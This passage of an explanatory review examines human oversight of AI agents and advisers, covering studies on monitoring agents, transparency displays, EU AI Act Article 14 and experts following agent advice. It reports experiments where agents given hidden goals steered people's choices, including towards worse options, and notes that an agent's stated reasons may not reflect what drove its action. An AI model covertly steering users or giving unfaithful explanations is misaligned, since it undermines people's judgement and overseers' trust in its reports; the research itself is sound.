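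People watching the agent avoided pre-selected options 80% of the time, compared with 33% when they worked alone. For trick questions, the figures were 82% and 45%. They avoided forced registration less often when watching the agent, 25% of the time compared with 40%. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a decline in two. Each figure comes from only about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine percentage points.

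Some of the improvement may be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it had resisted dark patterns better than five other agents. People also tended to abandon a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Stopping protected them even from tricks they hadn't identified, as a stop button should. But participants lost nothing by skipping a recording, and someone who wanted to buy the product might have been less cautious.

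While following the agent, people also overlooked the rest of the page and reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone. One person said they "did not even see other ones" because the agent had already picked a product. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The interface let people stop the agent, but they spent much of their available time working out what it was doing.

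The runs were recordings, so people could not correct the agent or take over from it. Many wanted more control. They were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search for information, but wanted to choose between products themselves. One suggested that the agent offer its top three choices and let the user decide.

### More output than anyone can read

A person can watch one agent, but many people now run several. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

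*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports how long a week's output would take to read at 250 words a minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications; 26 in legal, policy and trust; 43 in finance and accounting; and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of it.

People don't need to read all of an agent's output, since much of it is probably intermediate work that doesn't affect anything else. But they then depend on something to pick out what matters, and agents are not good at this yet. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compares agents to children who sound equally desperate whether they have cut a finger or want a juice box opened. People can't tell which request has a deadline if every request seems urgent.

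Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person. This delay gives people time to think before something happens, so although a company will naturally see it as a bottleneck, shortening it everywhere would remove protection as well as waste. The obvious delays to cut are those before reversible steps.

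Employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and the share of their interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Some use agents to sort requests from other agents. This may be unavoidable at such volumes, but a sorting agent can also fail without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how well AI companies oversee their agents and can intervene in the agents' actions. The most informative measure would compare how long people take to respond to a harmful action with how long the harm takes, whereas a count of the actions they reviewed would be of little use.

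### When oversight is someone's job

People often review records afterwards when there is too much to watch live. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant on a university statistics course with 159 students. The tutors read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

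This kind of review can protect only later students, because the current one has already read the answer, and it does so only if the feedback changes the assistant. The feedback went into the system only once during the study because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. The tutors disliked how repetitive the work was, felt cut off from the students and from each other, and could not see whether their feedback made any difference.

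Towards the end, Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to focus on, which made the work more stimulating, and a way to share conversations gave them a sense of community. The tutors still didn't know whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design can't fix this unless the feedback actually reaches the system and the people it affects.

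The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show that better interfaces lead to better oversight. It also measured how the tutors experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught. It does suggest that a person with enough time and a working control might still not use the control, because someone who has never seen an intervention change anything has little reason to keep intervening.

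### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which calls for effective oversight of high-risk systems, covers both the interface and the people who use it. Developers must include suitable interface tools, and the oversight measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

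- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, the EU AI Act requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

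None of this applies yet, because amendments have postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the rule will not cover many of the agents people use at work. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include settling a supplier's invoice or clearing disk space. Faas and colleagues note that Article 14 may apply when AI helps to grade or assess students.

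The article explicitly covers stopping, overriding and reversing, and its requirement for a safe state accounts for the danger of a sudden halt. But it sets no time limit. The file-clearing agent has a working stop button, and its user may be trained, alert to automation bias and authorised to press it, but the agent deletes the contracts in two seconds. Regulators could reasonably decide that this is not effective oversight of a high-risk system, but they would need evidence of how long the harm takes and how long real overseers need to intervene. The article does not expressly require developers to measure either.

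## Does showing people what the AI is doing help them control it?

To stay in control, a person who has time to step in must still work out whether the AI has made a mistake. In experiments, interfaces that show more of what the AI is doing often make people faster and more accurate overall, but they are less reliable at helping people catch the AI's mistakes.

### What an interface can show

An interface can show what an AI system is doing, why, how confident it is and what it expects to happen next. In the invoice dispute, the agent could show the clerk that it is preparing to pay €4,000 because the delivery note records only 100 chairs, that it is 95% sure, and that the supplier will probably accept the sum. The clerk could read all of this and still not learn about the paper note at the second site.

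Many researchers design such displays using a model that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes the model's three levels. Level 1 shows the system's goals and intentions, Level 2 adds the reasoning behind its advice, and Level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts if the person follows that advice. The levels roughly match the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). A confidence figure, such as 95%, is harder to place in the model because it overlaps with Level 3 but doesn't show how the system works.

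### How much transparency helps

The widest survey of the evidence, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), reviewed 17 experiments on safety-critical work, such as directing drones or running a nuclear plant. Eight of them used Chen's model. The benefits of transparency depended on the task.

| Task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
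|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the system's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions with no added workload; mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise the system and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better performance and awareness, often with less workload |
| Only monitor the system | 6 | Unclear |

The evidence is weakest for people who only monitor, whose role is closest to that of someone watching an unattended agent. Most of the experiments on them did not measure performance, since the participants had nothing to do but watch. Of all 17 experiments, only nine measured situation awareness, and only five measured awareness, workload and performance together. Twelve used people with no expertise in the work. The number of participants ranged from 10 to 176, and the papers reported their statistics so differently that van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect.

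Designers can reduce the lumberjack effect by automating less, but then they lose some of the benefit that automation brings while it works. In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) suggested that transparency could reduce the effect without that loss, and called this a "free lunch".

The evidence came from 48 people with air traffic control experience. An automated aid gave them advice on keeping aircraft apart, such as having one climb. After several rounds of perfect advice, it directed an aircraft into the path of another. Half the controllers had only the usual map-like radar view, which makes it hard to judge heights. The other half also had a side view showing altitude. The group with the side view did slightly better while the aid was right and much better when it first failed, and they knew more about the state of the traffic.

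Wickens counts it as transparency to show clearly the data that automation works from, but this is quite different from an explanation. The side view gave controllers their own evidence about whether a climb was safe, which they would have needed even if they had understood the aid perfectly. Wickens also acknowledges that the full experiment remains to be done, because this one did not test what happens when a less automated aid fails.

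Meta-analyses have not settled how general the benefit of transparency is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two narrative reviews and a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023), as evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. But in a meta-analysis of ten studies, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Both can be right, since some displays can help a great deal even if the average display does not.

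### The cost of another display

Reading the information on an interface takes attention. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In two of them, designers put information about the automation mostly beside the plant components it controlled, and operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported less workload. In the third, an agent ran large parts of the plant by itself, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators with these displays noticed fewer problems and checked less. The separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, but the type of automation also changed, so the experiments can't show which change was responsible.

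*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army report, describes an experiment with 24 military aviators. In a desktop simulation, the aviators responded to warning lights, tuned radios, tracked a target and managed fuel, all at once. Automation could take over any of these tasks when a model estimated that the aviator had too much to do. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. The researchers also varied whether the automation took over a task without asking or suggested doing so and let the aviator decide.

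Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend hiding such information by default during operations. The averages in their table contradict much of this. After each session, the aviators rated their workload almost the same with the panel as without it. With the panel, they scored higher on multitasking (about 0.80 against 0.63) and much higher on anticipating what would happen next (0.63 against 0.29), but somewhat lower on understanding the current situation (0.70 against 0.78). Unless the table contains errors, the report is weak evidence against transparency.

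The result for handoffs is more consistent. Aviators understood the situation better when they decided on each handoff themselves (0.84 against 0.64). This fits the idea that people keep a situation in mind better when they choose the actions. However, one question was about which tasks the automation had recently handled, and people are bound to remember that better if they decided on the handoffs themselves.

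### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Showing people how a program reached its recommendation can improve their overall accuracy without making them any better at catching its mistakes. This happened in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, in which 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. In each mission, they had 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, adjusting for conditions such as rain. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half of the missions, charts showed which conditions the program had included and how it had calculated each score. If it had left out rain, the chart had no rain symbol, so an attentive student could find the error.

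With the charts, students accepted right advice more often, made correct decisions faster and found the work easier, but they didn't reject wrong advice more often. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment with a similar task, in which people rejected wrong advice less often when the display showed them more information.

About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these meant 90% and 60%. They followed the advice less when confidence was low, but they were no more accurate overall than students who never saw the confidence ratings.

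For example, out of 100 recommendations with 60% confidence, 60 are right and 40 are wrong. If a student grows warier and rejects ten more of them without checking more carefully, they avoid four mistakes but lose six good recommendations. A low confidence figure helps if it prompts people to check the advice, or if the advice is so often wrong that they should reject it. In an earlier experiment with pilots, low-confidence advice about ice on the aircraft was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a good strategy.

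An explanation can push people towards an AI's answer whether that answer is right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission test questions. An AI, which was about as accurate as they were, recommended an answer and showed its confidence. Some people also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or, for the law school questions, a short written argument. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% with the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. The explanation tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

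The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but, as with the students and their confidence labels, this did not improve their overall accuracy.

### Understanding a system and still missing its mistake

Understanding how a system works may not help people catch more of its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a formula. Everyone in an experiment saw the same estimates from the formula, but only some saw the formula itself.

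People who saw a short formula for pricing apartments by floor area and number of bathrooms were better at predicting its estimates. But the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the first experiment with lower prices and got the same result. In the third, people first estimated all the prices themselves, and those who then saw the formula corrected the mistake as well as those who didn't see it. The researchers suspected that the formula had been distracting people from the apartment. So in the fourth experiment they showed some people a message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message led people to correct the estimates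 more and essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

The participants were members of the public using one simple formula, and a professional valuer might have noticed the bathrooms without help. But people can know how a system works without noticing that it doesn't suit a particular case. The clerk may know that the agent relies on digital delivery notes and still not ask whether all of this supplier's deliveries are in the digital file.

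### When is an explanation worth checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation therefore stops people from accepting wrong answers only if it makes checking much easier. Highlighting a few words in a short review saves little effort, because the whole review is easy to read.

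In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its proposed path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. Seeing the path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation, presumably because people still had to trace them through the maze. None of the 15 people who saw a version where the path turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

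The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent. Suppose it gets 5% of disputes wrong, each mistake costs €200, and the clerk's time costs €40 an hour. If the clerk accepts its answers unread, mistakes cost an average of €10 per dispute. The clerk could instead work out each dispute by hand, read a long written rationale, or look at a short list of delivery sites whose records the agent did not search. Suppose the clerk catches every mistake by working by hand, and 80% of them with either the rationale or the list.

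| What the clerk does | Time | Cost of time | Average cost of remaining mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer unread | none | €0 | €10 | €10 |
| Works out the dispute by hand | 30 min | €20 | €0 | €20 |
| Checks the long rationale | 18 min | €12 | €2 | €14 |
| Checks the short list | 3 min | €2 | €2 | €4 |

Checking the rationale costs less than doing the task, but the clerk still does better to accept the answer without checking it. An explanation is worth checking only if the time spent on it also costs less than the mistakes that checking prevents. If each mistake cost €1,000, accepting answers unchecked would cost €50 per dispute, more than any other option. The short list would still cost the least, at €12.

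Several other experiments with uncrewed vehicles fit this account. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people checked the automation more on high-risk missions and rejected more of its wrong advice. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, when people's trust was misplaced, a message told them to take their time and check carefully, but it did not make them more accurate. Such a message doesn't make checking easier. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people were less accurate with 12 seconds per decision than with 25, and a more transparent display did not prevent this.

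*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk* also found that people with more transparent displays checked the automation less but were no more accurate. The paper describes the reduced checking as a benefit because it saves time. For an overseer, checking less is a benefit only if the display reveals the mistakes that checking would have found.

The account has weaknesses. When an explanation doesn't help, one can always say afterwards that it saved too little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted that the path would help on medium mazes, and it didn't. And people can sensibly judge whether checking is worth the effort only if they know roughly how often the AI is wrong. A clerk who has never seen the agent make a mistake may think even three minutes of checking is a waste.

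### Reading an agent's log and its reasons

Anyone who looked closely could always see the AI's mistake, from the path in the maze studies and from the charts in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment. Language-model agents may make mistakes that people cannot see even when they look closely, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to them.

An agent's interface usually combines two kinds of information. The software around the model logs which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and what came back. The model writes the reasons, the plan and any statement of confidence. The log may be long and hard to follow, but it records what happened. The reasons the model gives, however, may not match what drove the action. For example, the agent might settle on €4,000 because its instructions stress saving money, then cite the delivery note as its reason. A clerk who checked that reason would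 find a real delivery note for 100 chairs and approve the payment.

Even an accurate explanation may not reveal a mistake. Suppose the agent really did choose €4,000 because of the delivery note. Its explanation is then accurate and easy to follow, but the agent went wrong because of something it never looked at. If the clerk spends three minutes on an explanation that reveals none of the agent's mistakes, each dispute costs €12 on average, which is more than accepting the answer without reading the explanation.

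The log could reveal this error, because it would contain no search of the second site's records. But the clerk would have to notice that the search was missing from a long list, just as the students had to notice a missing symbol on a chart. In the recent studies of agents by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, some people overlooked even errors and actions that the display showed, so the clerk would probably struggle.

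A short, specific warning would probably help more than a fuller account of the agent's reasoning. The clerk's screen might read, "This supplier delivers to two sites. The agent found records for only one." Ordinary software could produce this by comparing the supplier's delivery addresses with the log, so the model would not have to detect its own mistake. Like the message about bedrooms and bathrooms, the warning points to what is unusual about the case. However, someone has to anticipate this kind of error and write a rule for it, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew in advance which apartments were odd.

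To catch errors that nobody has anticipated, the clerk needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, like the controllers' side view. The interface could show the supplier's latest letter next to the proposed refusal. A clerk who sees the supplier insisting on the full €4,800 for a second time might wonder why it is so sure, and call the caretaker. Reading the letter takes longer than reading the agent's summary, so it makes more sense to show it before a refusal or a large payment than before every routine payment.

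## If the AI only advises, does the person still decide?

A company that doubts its staff will catch an agent's mistakes can limit the AI to giving advice, so that a person makes every choice. In the invoice dispute, the adviser in the chat window can answer €4,000, but this has no effect unless the clerk pays that sum.

The argument for advisory AI is that its errors do harm only if a person agrees with them. Suppose a clerk uses an AI adviser to settle 100 disputes, each with two possible answers. The adviser gets 10 wrong, and the clerk working alone would get 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the clerk would agree with only two of the adviser's ten wrong answers. Many people also expect the expert to keep the important choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes code, runs the numbers and offers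 advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence.

The benefit depends on the clerk forming a view independently of the AI. If the clerk reads the AI's answers first and accepts 80% of the wrong ones, eight wrong answers get through instead of two. The clerk has the same formal control in both cases.

### An agent with randomly assigned preferences

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how far experts follow an agent's advice. The trial asked 50 analysts who specialised in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) to evaluate an advice service that a fictional farming cooperative subsidised for its members. They had to estimate how much the service helped and recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to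 the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026).

Each analyst had to make five decisions with no single right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the farms directly, adjusting for their differences |
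| Farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Each farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count more |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | End it |

The analysts worked with Claude Code for about an hour. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and hidden instructions told it to argue for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the instructions also required the agent to be honest, not tamper with the data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had set the agent's preferences.

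On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have done so about half the time, because its preference was set by a coin flip. Herdagdelen and colleagues express the same result as a difference of 72 percentage points, which is the gap between choosing an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the alternative.

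Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. They were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than analysts whose agent agreed with them. This is the clearest sign that the agent changed people's minds, because the rest of the 86% includes many people who probably had no view beforehand. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

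The analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. But when they explained these choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An employer would learn very little from their explanations about how much the AI had contributed.

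### The weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had much less effect. It shifted recommendations by 17 points, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.069). Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, and found a difference of 23 points, with even weaker evidence (p = 0.110).

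This is less reassuring than it looks, because the earlier choices had already done much to determine the recommendation the board acts on. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), another Chinese report, explains that each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, easily enough to move it across the board's threshold. Herdagdelen and colleagues also tried to predict whether each analyst would recommend expanding or ending the service, using only the four coin flips for the earlier decisions. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore resist the agent's view on the final question and still reach the conclusion that the agent had made likely an hour earlier.

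That further analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance. They registered a plan for their main analyses, but only after 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result, and registering late gives less protection. It is hard to see how this could produce a difference of 72 points, but the smaller effects warrant more caution.

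A more serious limit is that the trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. A farm economist might have had firm views on how to measure productivity. Just under a third of the sample had at most two years' experience in analysis, although 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. IT之家 reports no reliable reduction in the agent's influence from experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. But with only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

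The agent also had instructions to favor certain options, which agents usually don't. But it showed preferences even without those instructions, making the same five choices in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no preferences.

### Why experts follow the first suggestion

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one hears. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the wheel was irrelevant.

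Professional experience doesn't necessarily protect people from being influenced by a number they are shown. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the asking price influenced their judgements as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

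Anchoring probably explains only part of the trial's result, because the AI agent gave reasons and the wheel didn't. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, the analysts heard mostly one side, since the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

### Following advice is not the same as making a mistake

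Most research on overreliance measures how often people accept wrong advice. That measure doesn't work here, because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly for its option. It is reasonable for an analyst with no view on how to weight farms to accept a good argument for counting them equally, as people do with colleagues every day.

The AI also seems to have improved the technical quality of the work. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of the analyses done with AI (about three of 50) and 55% of those done without it (about six of 11). It also reports median times of 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. The comparison group had only 11 people, and according to 新智元 they had chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, a client would probably prefer the analyses done with AI.

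This harms the client, who learns less about what the expert thinks. The agent could make a good case for either option, so the choice depended mainly on which case it had made. In ordinary use, the model's usual preference determines which case it makes, instead of the coin flip. Suppose a board hires two analysts independently and both recommend ending the service. Their agreement would normally make the board more confident, but if both used the same agent, the second opinion may add almost nothing. A reviewer checking for mistakes wouldn't notice this, because neither report contains any.

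When one option is best, deferring to an AI can mean choosing a worse one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be best. Some advisers had a secret goal of steering people towards a worse option, and they raised the odds that people preferred one roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% of people whose adviser had only the secret goal still called it helpful, compared with 98% of those with a neutral adviser.

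The decisions in that experiment were hypothetical, and people might be warier with their own money. But in both the experiment and the trial, people followed an adviser that made a reasonable-sounding case, and whether this harms people depends largely on how good the adviser is. Participants could always refuse the advice, but they did so too rarely to get much protection from a bad adviser.

### Who makes the decisions in ordinary use?

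Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) seems to show people much more in control. It examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

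Most choices in the farming trial would count as planning, so the two results appear to conflict. They may be compatible, because the usage study measured who made a decision, while the trial measured what influenced it. If an agent argues for one method and the user replies "fine, use that", a classifier could reasonably attribute the decision to the user. Suppose the classifier attributes seven of a session's ten planning decisions to the user. If the user arrived with a view on three of these and took the agent's suggestion on the other four, the 70% is correct, but only three decisions began with the user.

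People usually open Claude Code with a goal already in mind, such as making a page load faster, and the agent has little influence over that goal. In the trial, by contrast, the researchers gave the analysts their goal, and the analysts then faced choices they may never have considered. People may well have more influence over what an agent works on than over how it handles ambiguous questions along the way.

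Some of those questions may never reach the user. One line of code can determine whether each farm counts equally, and an agent might write that line as a detail of execution. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report on interviews with 17 scientists, notes that someone who hands over data analysis needs to understand which methods the system used. In the Claude Code sessions, each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, so a user could easily miss such a line.

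Expertise may help more when there is a mistake to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output. In the farming trial, careful checking would not have given an expert a reason to reject either option.

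### Do people and AI do better together?

If people keep the final decision, they should ideally add something to the AI's advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

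When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A likely reason is that people who know a task well can tell when to override the AI, while others reject good advice about as often as bad.

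The type of task also mattered. People and AI working together did worse on decisions, such as classifying an image, than the better of the two did alone. They did better at creating things such as text, although their gain over the better of the two was not statistically significant. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks.

These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since. It now outperforms people on more tasks, and the experiments found that human involvement tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was better than the person. If an AI adviser is right 99% of the time, a person has few chances to help and many chances to overrule it wrongly. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of control, because it counts every error equally. A person who wrongly rejects four good answers but stops one disastrous payment lowers the accuracy score, yet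 may be well worth having.

Later evidence is mixed. In one experiment, 288 researchers worked in 103 teams to reproduce published results in social science. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of the results, compared with 91% for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37% for teams that mostly left the work to it. Although people did far better than the AI, the assistant gave them no measurable advantage, and the teams without it found more of the major coding errors. Current models would do much better alone than that version of ChatGPT did. In the farming trial, by contrast, the analysts with AI produced fewer flawed analyses, but the trial doesn't show whether they improved on what the agent would have done without them.

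### Deciding before seeing the advice

The simplest way to preserve a person's own view is to ask for it first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In the study, 199 people were asked to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. In one design, people decided first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they had to wait for its suggestion, and in the third, they saw the suggestion only if they asked for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the AI simply showed its suggestion and an explanation.

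People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to prevent them from following wrong advice. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the one that protects its staff least. Most of the benefit from the designs went to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding first also takes time. In the example of 100 disputes, the clerk would disagree with eight of the adviser's ten wrong answers, but also with 18 of its 90 right ones. If the clerk always kept the first answer, 20 disputes would end wrongly, twice as many as if the clerk had accepted the advice. The benefit comes from reviewing the 26 disagreements. At half an hour each, the first answers would take 50 hours and the reviews another 13. If the clerk always found the right answer on review, only two mistakes would remain.

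A quicker version, which KIberblick recommends, is to write down a preference before asking the AI. This takes a minute, but a hasty guess is less likely to be right and easier to abandon. The trial gives some reason to doubt both versions. Analysts who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. They kept it the other 40% of the time, which is more often than analysts overall went against the agent's preference. But those who took a side may have been more confident or better informed, so the trial doesn't show that asking everyone to take one would have the same effect.

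Waiting for the AI's answer takes less effort than deciding before seeing it, but a delay only helps if people use the time to think. A clerk who has to wait 30 seconds for an answer may read the supplier's letter or check their phone. Someone who handles 100 disputes a day would spend 50 minutes waiting, and would probably look for a way to switch the delay off.

### Showing the case for each side

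Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. They didn't test either idea. Presenting arguments for each option seems well suited to choices like those in the farming trial, where the analysts' main difficulty was hearing only one side. In the invoice dispute, an agent making the best case for paying €4,800 would have to explain why the supplier is so insistent, and might raise the possibility that the chairs went somewhere else.

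Showing arguments for both sides is riskier when a question has one right answer. A fluent argument for the wrong answer can make a clear question look balanced. In the experiment with beer reviews, showing evidence against the AI's answer made people agree with the AI less but did not make them more accurate. People also have to read twice as much, and a model that is strongly biased towards one side might write a better argument for it.

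Where the agent can do the calculations, it could show the consequences of each choice instead of arguing about them. Before signing an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to know how its conclusions would change under other choices, and suggests standing instructions that make the agent state the choices it is making. The farming analysis had four choices with two options each, which gives 16 versions. An agent could run them all in minutes and report how many clear the board's threshold. If 15 do, it hardly matters whose preferences determined the method, but if eight do, the board should know that the evidence is inconclusive. The analyst would still depend on the agent to list the right choices, because the 16 versions wouldn't show the effect of any choice it left out.

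None of these methods is worth using on every decision. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues advise organisations to identify which decisions need a person's independent judgement and to set aside time for them. For the accounts clerk, those might be refusals and unusually large payments. The clerk could make these decisions before reading the adviser's answer, and read the answer first for everything else.

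## Does it matter whether the AI looks like a tool, a character or a robot?

The clerk's adviser could be a tool in the accounting program, a talking character on the screen or a robot beside the desk. In each case its answer of €4,000 is wrong, and the clerk has the same authority to reject it. The form affects control only if it changes whether the clerk checks the figure, overrules it or switches the adviser off. Many studies measure how much people like or trust an AI, but people can like an adviser and still check its work.

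### Robots, characters and embedded AI

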